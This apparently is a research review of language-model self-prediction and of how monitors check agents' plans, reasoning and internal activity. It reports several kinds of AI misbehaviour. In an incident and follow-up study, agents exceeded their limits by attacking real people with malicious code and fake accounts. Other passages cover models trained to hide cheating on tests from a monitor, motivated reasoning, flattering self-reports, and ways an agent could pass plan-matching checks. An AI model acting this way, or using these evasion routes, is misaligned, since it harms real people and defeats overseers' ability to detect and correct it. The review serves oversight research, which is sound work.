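An announcement can be an honest forecast only if the model can predict what it is about to do. Most of the experiments below test this by asking for the prediction in one conversation and measuring the behaviour in another, so the model can't fit its work to the prediction.

Models are noticeably better at predicting single outputs, at least short ones, than at predicting their tendencies across many situations. Checking a prediction about one output, such as "I will solve this problem in 800 tokens", takes one run, while checking a tendency, such as "I don't change my answer just because a user objects", takes many runs in many situations.

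### Predicting one short answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that much of the later work builds on. It asks a model to predict some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, without writing any reasoning first. In one example, the model completes "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", so it should predict "i" as the second character of its output. Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

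Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. Its accuracy on datasets not used in training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

GPT-4o might have improved just by learning patterns in the examples, which any other model could learn too. To check, the researchers trained each model on records of the other's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5 per cent. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4 per cent. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy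 on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

In another experiment, researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. The predictions had partly followed the change, even though the new examples contained no questions about the model's own behaviour.

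Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it works out internally that it would write "Fuji", then reports the second letter. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Self-simulation would also explain these failures, because a model can't work through a whole review internally before it writes the first word.

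The models' failure to predict their response lengths is the result most relevant to token budgets. SelfBudgeter learned to announce budgets close to its response lengths, but it could also adjust its response to fit the announced budget, which the models in this test could not do.

### Self-knowledge without self-observation

Other researchers accept that models can predict themselves better than other models can predict them, but dispute what this means. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that a model predicts another model better the more alike the two are, so it should predict itself best. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce.

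Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes that language models model themselves better than they model others because they have access to their own learned concepts. He doesn't think the experiments show models observing their own processing. Similarly, a person can guess which of two jokes they would laugh at by reading both, without knowing how they process humour.

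*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "I was guessing". A model that simulates its own answer meets only the first condition.

They also found weaknesses in some earlier experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models may not have needed any access to their own activity.

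In the main experiment, Lindsey added the direction for a concept to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models, with extra trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity directly. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than the tampering itself.

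Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to announcements because it concerns what a model meant to say. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the direction for "bread" to Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the direction after the word had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The experiment tested single words, not plans or budgets.

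Whether the model observed itself or simulated itself matters little to someone checking a budget's accuracy, but it suggests where predictions will fail. Self-simulation should predict the next few words well but become unreliable over a long solution.

### Models with no training in self-prediction

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any fine-tuning, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them across four tasks. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real advantage. In one task, models had to predict a particular word among the first ten of their reply, and scores ranged from 38.2 to 60.4 per cent.

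In a second task, models had to predict, without reasoning, which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have internal access to their long-term behaviour. Another possible explanation is that asking for a considered decision simply produces a more considered answer. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation, because the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma when predicting than when answering directly.

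*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) reports weaker results from 15 models. The models had to say which of the words they were given would appear in their own lists of associations. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. However, most of the given words were not in the models' lists, so a model that always said "no" would also have beaten 50 per cent.

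Their difficulty test is more relevant to budgets. Each model ranked four questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Questions it got wrong counted as harder than those it got right, and among questions with the same result, those that took more tokens counted as harder. The larger models put about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60 per cent. Reasoning models did no better than models without reasoning, at 68.3 against 68.7 per cent. A model that can't tell which of two questions will take it longer can't set sensible budgets for them, though these models had not been trained to rank questions.

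### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

In some tests, researchers ask a model whether an edit to its prompt would change its behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question, including this one. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. Both predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would not change their answer. With the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

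Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts its own behaviour. If edits change a model's answer in only 5 per cent of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much better a model predicts than a simple rule like this. By that measure, current models have some skill but score well below the maximum.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict how often its code for a programming problem about nested brackets would call any of a list of built-in functions. It answered 92 per cent, explaining that most solutions use one of them, *max*. Only one of its five solutions did. Five solutions are too few to establish the true rate, but Claude's reasoning was about how people usually solve the problem rather than how Claude does.

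Reinforcement learning on questions like these improved the overall scores of models from three families, but didn't reliably give them an advantage in predicting themselves. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b each did better on their own behaviour in one of the tasks.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases for *Would This Change Your Answer?* mainly from real users' conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Such experiments let the researchers ask the model questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would change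 its description.

One study trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer questions about their own responses. On new cases, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no special knowledge of either model. The study then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's records as well as their own. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so what the models had learned about themselves was evidently something another model could learn too.

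### Describing a tendency

*Strangers to Themselves* is the most thorough test of whether models know their own tendencies. Its nine evaluations cover behaviours such as giving in to users, lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking rules while using tools. It tests six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last three are tested both with and without reasoning, which makes twelve model entries in total.

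The study divides each evaluation into conditions and measures a rate for each one. One evaluation tests whether the model gives in to users. Its conditions are school and university subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a right answer when a user disagrees. The model or another predictor then estimates the rate for every condition. The score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

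| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | +0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | +0.16 |
| Model shown its own record on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 shown the same record | +0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact questions | +0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 |
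| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The models' predictions about themselves seem to apply just as well to other AI agents. The predictions were no less accurate when the questions were about AI agents in general (+0.28) than when they were about the model itself (+0.24), and the small difference could be chance. In the same way, someone who says they would be more nervous giving a speech than eating lunch is probably right, but would be just as right about most other people. Without the questions about AI agents in general, the +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge.

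The two scores could be similar even for a model with self-knowledge, if it answers the general question by working out what it would do itself. Its answers to that question should then fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The fit was nearly the same, at +0.27 for its own behaviour and +0.25 for other models', which makes this explanation unlikely.

In some of the evaluations, little of the behaviour was specific to individual models. Largely the same subjects are hard for different models, so only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation in their accuracy was specific to one model. For rule-breaking with tools, the model-specific share was as much as 97 per cent, and the models still predicted their own behaviour poorly. However, those tasks run over many turns and the models saw only the opening situation, so they also had to forecast a long interaction.

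When models were shown the exact questions, their answers about themselves added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted, correlating at +0.12 with the part of their behaviour left unexplained. That could reflect slight self-knowledge or just a good reading of the questions. The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

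### The flattering shift

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when models could see the exact questions. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, models gave higher estimates for themselves. The researchers decided to compare the two kinds of estimate after seeing the test results, so this comparison is less secure than the findings from analyses they had specified in advance.

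The reason may be that models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when the question was about "you". In that case, 72 per cent of their estimates were exactly zero. When the researchers changed only the subject of the question to AI agents in general, the share of zeros fell to 49 per cent, and models more often reasoned about how frequently the behaviour would occur.

Ezra and colleagues saw errors in the same direction when they asked models to predict whether they would answer various harmless and harmful requests. For nearly all the models, most of the wrong predictions were cases where the model said it would refuse, then answered. An agent that writes "I will not edit the tests" in its plan may likewise be stating a rule that has little bearing on how often the agent edits them.

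### Training a model on its own record

Researchers can try to teach a model about its tendencies by training it on measurements of them. But as with Kim and colleagues' forecasts, training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour.

Suppose a model answers yes to 60 per cent of a certain kind of question, and researchers train it to say "60" when asked for that rate. If the training also raises the rate to 70 per cent, the model's answer is correct only for its old behaviour. The researchers could retrain the original model to say "70", but this might change the rate again. They reach a fixed point when the trained model's rate matches the number it was trained to say. This is the same problem as finding a stable forecast when the forecast affects the outcome, except that here the training causes the change, even if nobody asks the model for a prediction.

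*Strangers to Themselves* tested this on four models by measuring how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The researchers chose this tendency because it varies a great deal between models, so general knowledge of AI would not help. They measured the gap for many kinds of question, trained each model on its own measurements, and tested its predictions on 40 kinds left out of the training. They then measured the trained model's behaviour again. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and its behaviour, and the average amount by which training moved the gap.

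| Model | Before training | After training, against new behaviour | After training, against old behaviour | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so it came close to a fixed point in one round. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so scoring them only against the training record would have overstated its self-knowledge by 0.10. According to the paper's text, Llama is the model that partly describes its old behaviour, but in these figures its predictions fit its new behaviour better. Either way, the result depends on which behaviour researchers compare the predictions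 with, and they can only establish the current behaviour by measuring it again.

Training can also make a model easier to predict without teaching it anything about itself. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 during training. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had begun to behave more like them. The difference of 0.29 could be self-knowledge. For the other three models, the difference was between 0.07 and 0.14. A model can raise its score for matching its plan or budget in the same way, by choosing standard solutions.

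The new self-knowledge was also narrow, as training on rates didn't consistently help models predict their behaviour on the other evaluations. The researchers then tried the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 questions about single answers. Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the average correlation for its self-reported tendencies went only from +0.18 to +0.19. Qwen3-30B improved from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent on single answers and from +0.13 to +0.20 on tendencies.

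The paper's explanation is a hypothesis. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it will give, so training only has to connect that information to a stated prediction. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in the activity for any single situation, so training can only teach the model to associate a kind of question with a number, and the model has no way to extend that association to other kinds of question.

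### Descriptions that keep up with behaviour

A model's descriptions of its behaviour can keep up with changes in that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed, such as a hint that the answer is A. The labels came from the model's behaviour before training and stayed fixed. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

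The model drifted a little despite the penalty on drift, so some of the labels became out of date. On questions where the old labels disagreed with the model's current behaviour, its descriptions matched the current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of users' stories and 63 per cent for refusals, even though it had learned from the outdated labels. Without the penalty, the descriptions fitted the original model better than the current one.

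Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt to another. In the model with the penalty, changes that moved the answer tended to move the description too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model without it. The model with the penalty seems to have learned to use some of the same computation for the answer and the description.

These results weaken the idea that a model trained on a fixed record of its behaviour must end up describing how it used to behave. Zeng and colleagues also found no significant difference between updating the labels during training and leaving them fixed. However, both studies tested predictions about particular prompts, where self-prediction is easiest to train, and Guo and colleagues had to measure the behaviour again to know that the descriptions still matched it.

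### Predictions read from internal activity

A probe can sometimes predict a model's behaviour without a self-report from the model. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. When confident enough, the probes predicted the answer the model would give after a chain of thought. Across 27 classification datasets, using these predictions in place of the reasoning reduced computation by 65 per cent on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

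The probes also predicted refusals. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, they made confident predictions in 83 per cent of cases, and over 90 per cent of those were right. When Ezra and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether it would answer various requests, it was right 32 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differed, and the probes were trained on examples and could withhold a prediction. Still, a model's internal activity may contain a good prediction of its behaviour that the model doesn't state when asked.

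Dong and colleagues could predict the length of a model's response from the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt, but the models that Binder and colleagues trained could not state the length of their responses in advance.

Probes have some of the same limits as stated predictions. Ashok and May's probes did worse when the output was long and could not predict whether an answer would be correct. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's activity, and none of them helped it predict the effect of editing a prompt. One tool describes activity in ordinary language, but its descriptions explicitly included the relevant cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour. Activity recorded on one prompt seems to hold much more information about the answer to that prompt than about what the model would do with a different one.

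### Whether different tasks explain the disagreement

Results on models' self-knowledge mostly agree once they are sorted by what the models had to predict. Models have shown a clear advantage over other models in predicting properties of their own short answer to a given prompt. This advantage usually vanishes when they predict the effect of an edit or their tendencies across situations. Binder and colleagues saw this in their own study, where Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether hints and follow-up questions would sway it, and GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. *Strangers to Themselves* provides stronger evidence, because the same trained models improved greatly at predicting single answers but barely at all at predicting tendencies.

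Some results don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b had an advantage in predicting how often edits would change their own answers. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. An advantage would be expected there, because the question is about one short input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues also found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than other models'. This is easier to explain, because the software applies that setting after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model has little information about it.

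How well a model seems to predict itself also depends on which other model it is compared with. Binder and colleagues compared each model with another that had been trained on records of its behaviour, while Naphade and colleagues used models with no such training, which are easier to beat. If Song and colleagues are right about similarity, a very similar model would be harder to beat than a different one.

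Token budgets and plans fall between the easy and hard cases because they concern a single prompt but a long output. Asking a model for its budget in one conversation and measuring the length of its solution in another would show whether budgets and plans are closer to the easy cases or the hard ones.

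## What a monitor can learn from a plan and its execution

A monitor can review a written plan before the agent acts. If an agent is asked to repair a failing test and plans to delete it instead, a person can reject the plan before the agent deletes the test. The monitor can also compare the agent's later actions with the plan. Suppose an agent's plan is to edit one file, but it then opens the customer database. Someone reading only the log might think this was part of the job, but someone who also has the plan has a reason to ask about it.

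The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests AI models, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A match between plan and execution is evidence that a run is working as intended only if runs that go wrong match their plans less often than runs that go well.

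### How much a match is worth

In an invented example, an agent carries out 10,000 tasks. In 100 of them its aim has changed, so it pursues something other than what the user asked for. The other 9,900 runs are sound. Sound runs match their plans 60 per cent of the time, and runs with a changed aim match 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a matching run is sound:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | sound) / P(match | changed aim)

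One run in 100 has a changed aim, so the odds that a run is sound are 99 to 1 before anyone compares it with its plan. Sound runs match their plans 60 per cent of the time, and runs with a changed aim do so 20 per cent of the time, so a match triples the odds of soundness to 297 to 1. A mismatch occurs in 40 per cent of sound runs and 80 per cent of the others, so it doubles the odds of a changed aim, to about one run in 50.

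Now suppose that training with a matching reward raises the match rate to 98 per cent for runs with an unchanged aim and 97 per cent for runs with a changed aim. A match is then almost no evidence, since it moves the odds that the aim is unchanged from 99 to 1 to about 100 to 1. A mismatch still favours a changed aim by 3 to 2, but only 3 per cent of runs with a changed aim produce one.

The last column of the table adds a more hopeful case, in which the reward teaches the agent to follow its plan in sound runs but does not affect runs in which the aim has changed.

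| | No matching reward | All runs learn to match | Only sound runs learn to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound runs that match | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| Changed-aim runs that match | 20% | 97% | 20% |
| A match favours soundness by | 3 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| A mismatch favours a changed aim by | 2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Mismatched runs to review | 4,040 | 201 | 278 |
| Changed-aim runs among them | 80 | 3 | 80 |

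A matching reward could therefore help a monitor a great deal. In the last column, a reviewer finds the same 80 bad runs by reading 278 logs instead of 4,040. In the middle column, the reviewer finds only three bad runs, but a dashboard would show 98 per cent agreement in both cases.

The result depends largely on what the check counts. An agent whose aim has changed can still copy the words of its plan, write the planned number of tokens, or complete every planned step and add one of its own. Most runs failed the strict check by Oota and colleagues, but an agent that only added a step would have passed because the check allowed extra actions between planned steps. A check that also counted unplanned access to files or accounts would be harder for such an agent to pass, but it would also flag more departures that were sensible.

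None of the training experiments with budgets or written plans measured the match rate separately for runs in which the agent's aim changed. Developers could estimate this rate by giving some agents a hidden instruction partway through a task, such as to copy a file to another server, and counting how many still pass the check, both before and after training.

### Plans that any run would match

The plan "Read the code, fix the bug and check that it works" matches a run that repairs the fault, but it also matches a run that writes the expected answer into the program so that the test passes. With a plan this general, close to 100 per cent of both kinds of run will match, so a match doesn't help a monitor tell them apart, even if the model has never been rewarded for matching.

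A monitor can test how informative a plan is by giving only the task to an outsider, such as another model, and asking for a plan. If the outsider would write the same plan, the monitor learns nothing about the agent from the plan that it couldn't learn from the task. An outsider would probably not write the plan "swap the day and month in *parse_date*, add a test for 3 April and change no other file", which shows where the agent thinks the fault is.

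A predictable plan can still be useful as a standard for judging the run. Suppose an agent is asked to clear a build folder and plans to delete only the files in that folder. An outsider might have predicted the same plan, so the monitor learns little from it, but a run that deletes anything else clearly breaks it. A monitor should therefore also check which actions the plan rules out. Promises to avoid an action need particular care because models' predictions about themselves tend to be flattering.

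Researchers have a mathematical counterpart of the outsider test for reasoning text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures how much a model's reasoning reveals about its output beyond what the prompt reveals. The same calculation works for a plan. For one task, the model writes several plans, each followed by an execution. For an execution *e* and its own plan *a*, the score is

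log P(e | q, a) − log [average of P(e | q, a′) over all the plans a′]

Suppose there are four plans, and the relative likelihood of an execution is 8 after its own plan and 1, 1 and 2 after the others. These average 3, so the execution is about 2.7 times as likely after its own plan as it is on average across all four. If all four plans were vague enough to suit any execution, the ratio would be 1 and the score 0.

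A plan can score well without revealing what the monitor needs to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* splits the total information into what concerns a particular property, such as whether the code cheats, and everything else. A plan could reveal which programming library the agent will use but nothing about whether it will cheat. A model that pads every answer to an arbitrary announced length would also score well, because its announcements predict its output.

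### Reading the text and reading the activity

When a model's execution matches its plan, a monitor can't always tell from the text why. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions both with and without a hint that favoured one option. They labelled a response "aligned" if the model chose the hinted option both times, and "motivated" if it switched to that option when given the hint. With the hint present, both kinds of response end in the hinted option and may contain equally plausible reasoning.

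The hints were an expert's opinion, a tag in the question's formatting, and an answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it. The inserted answer produced the most motivated responses. It is also the hint most like an announcement, because the researchers asked the model to explain an answer that appeared to be its own.

The researchers then compared two detectors. The first was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The second was a probe that read the answering model's internal activity just before the reasoning began or at its end. For the expert and formatting hints, the researchers removed responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

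Before the model began reasoning, the probes could predict which runs would be motivated, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. At separating motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning clearly beat GPT-5 nano on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and beat it by less on Llama 3.1 8B. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after a formatting hint and argued for B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5 nano classified the answer as unaffected by the hint, while the probe scored it 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

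The comparison favoured the probes, which had been trained on thousands of labelled responses to the same kinds of question and hint, while GPT-5 nano had only instructions. A larger monitor, or one that had seen labelled examples, might have narrowed the gap. An early probe may also have detected questions on which the model was easy to sway, rather than a decision it had already made. An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 is high enough to help choose which runs to examine more closely, but too low to justify condemning a single run.

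The labels came from asking the question again without the hint, which is more direct than using either detector. A monitor that can rerun the model doesn't have to guess whether a hint or a plan changed the answer.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

Reading a plan is part of a wider practice of reading what models write while they work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for this practice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* on the grounds that current systems reason in human language, so people can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They also warned that this opportunity is fragile and that the method misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

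The method works partly because models have been bad at controlling what they write while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests in which 13 reasoning models were given instructions such as "reason only in lowercase letters" or "avoid certain words". The frontier models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. Their reasoning often acknowledged that they were failing to follow the instruction, but they still didn't correct it.

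That protection may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

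A matching reward might add to this trend. A model that learns to fit its reasoning to an announced length or list of topics is practising control over its reasoning, and OpenAI was glad to find that models are bad at this. Training with a matching reward could instead reduce control, which fell more than tenfold in one small model during reinforcement learning on maths. Running the same test before and after such training would show whether control rose or fell in a given model.

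A model can also be hard to monitor even though it follows its plans. GPT-6 Astra kept to its plans throughout the largest game-building projects described earlier. But according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

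In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without accessing the internet. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record with a summary, which the agent reads before it continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

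With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in three models. They didn't ask the models to predict what they would do, so the mismatch is between judgement and action. Still, a reviewer who approved a run because the agent gave the right answer about its limits would have been badly misled.

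Comparing Mythos 5's reasoning with its actions might not have helped either. The model often reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated character and therefore a fair target, so its attack was consistent with its reasoning, but the premise was false. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid argument for that premise. One is that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning but acknowledge that their evidence about its causes in training is indirect.

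A monitor has to check whether the evidence supports a plan's premises, as well as whether the actions match its steps. This is harder than checking the steps alone, and plausible arguments can still mislead the monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded after a similar incident of its own that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the invalid reasoning would have justified the actions.

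A monitor should also treat an agent that abandons a plan because of an obstacle very differently from one that abandons it on principle, even though the outcome is the same. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, they mainly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. Other models mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or out of bounds.

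The newer Claude models attacked far less often, at rates of 0 to 1 per cent. They also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

### What to reward, and what it costs

The safest way to reward announcements is probably to reward the forecast but not the agent's conformity to it. Kim and colleagues did this by asking for forecasts in a separate prompt, but they did not test whether the forecasts helped a monitor. A separate forecast also can't bind the agent, so this approach loses any discipline that a commitment might provide.

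Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a related idea within a single response. They rewarded reasoning that made the output following it more likely than other reasoning for the same prompt did, using essentially the score described above for plans. That reward changed only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. A separate penalty, applied only to the output tokens, discouraged the model from changing which outputs followed from a given piece of reasoning, and so from turning ordinary words into a private code.

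Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. One experiment started with this model, and the table shows how three further kinds of training affected it.

| Training | Programs that cheat | Cheating programs flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
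| Reward for informative reasoning, no penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

At the start, the monitor flagged cheating programs only half as often as the others, so a flag was evidence against cheating. After the full training, it flagged cheating programs nearly ten times as often as the others, and the share of all programs that cheated without being caught fell from about 85 per cent to 17. Without the penalty, the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating, but it flagged cheating programs less than three times as often as the others.

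A reward for being informative might teach a model to copy its answer into its reasoning, much as Qian and colleagues' agent copied its plan. But the monitors did almost as well after Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers they detected. The researchers also cut the reasoning short on the programming task and a customer-support task, and found that training had made the output depend more on the reasoning. Training did not increase this dependence on tests with harmful requests, but it did reduce the number of cases in which the model planned to comply and then gave a safe answer.

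Anwar and colleagues treat those unfulfilled plans as misleading evidence, which is reasonable if the monitor only has to predict the answer. The hacking exercise is a reason for caution, because a harmful plan that an agent didn't carry out could be the best warning available. The method also roughly doubled the length of the reasoning on a set of ethical questions, while the share of sentences that affected the answer fell from 7.3 to 4.3 per cent. The experiments did not cover announced plans or agents working over many steps, and Anwar and colleagues note that the gains might not persist under further training or deliberate evasion.

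*Recorded revisions* would let an agent abandon a bad plan without losing its reward. Agents have worked with plans they could revise, but the training experiments did not reward matching a revised plan. Someone has to read the revisions, and an agent could turn a harmless plan into a harmful one through small changes that each look reasonable. Comparing the last version with the first, as well as with the one before it, would catch some of this. An agent could also be required to get approval for any revision that adds a file, account or outside contact, but not for reordering its steps.

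Wu and colleagues rewarded a model for matching a token budget only when its answer was right. They did not compare this rule with one that also rewarded matches after wrong answers. The rule requires answers that software can check. It protects accuracy more than it helps a monitor, because a program can pass every test and still contain a back door.

Developers can keep some plans out of the reward by never showing them to a grader during training, so the model gains nothing directly from making them look good. OpenAI has committed to doing this for the reasoning of its frontier models. Developers can easily break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders could see the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Developers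 who follow the rule can't correct poor plans directly. The rule also offers incomplete protection, because the same parameters write the plan and the rewarded output. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding outputs alone can teach a model to obscure its reasoning.

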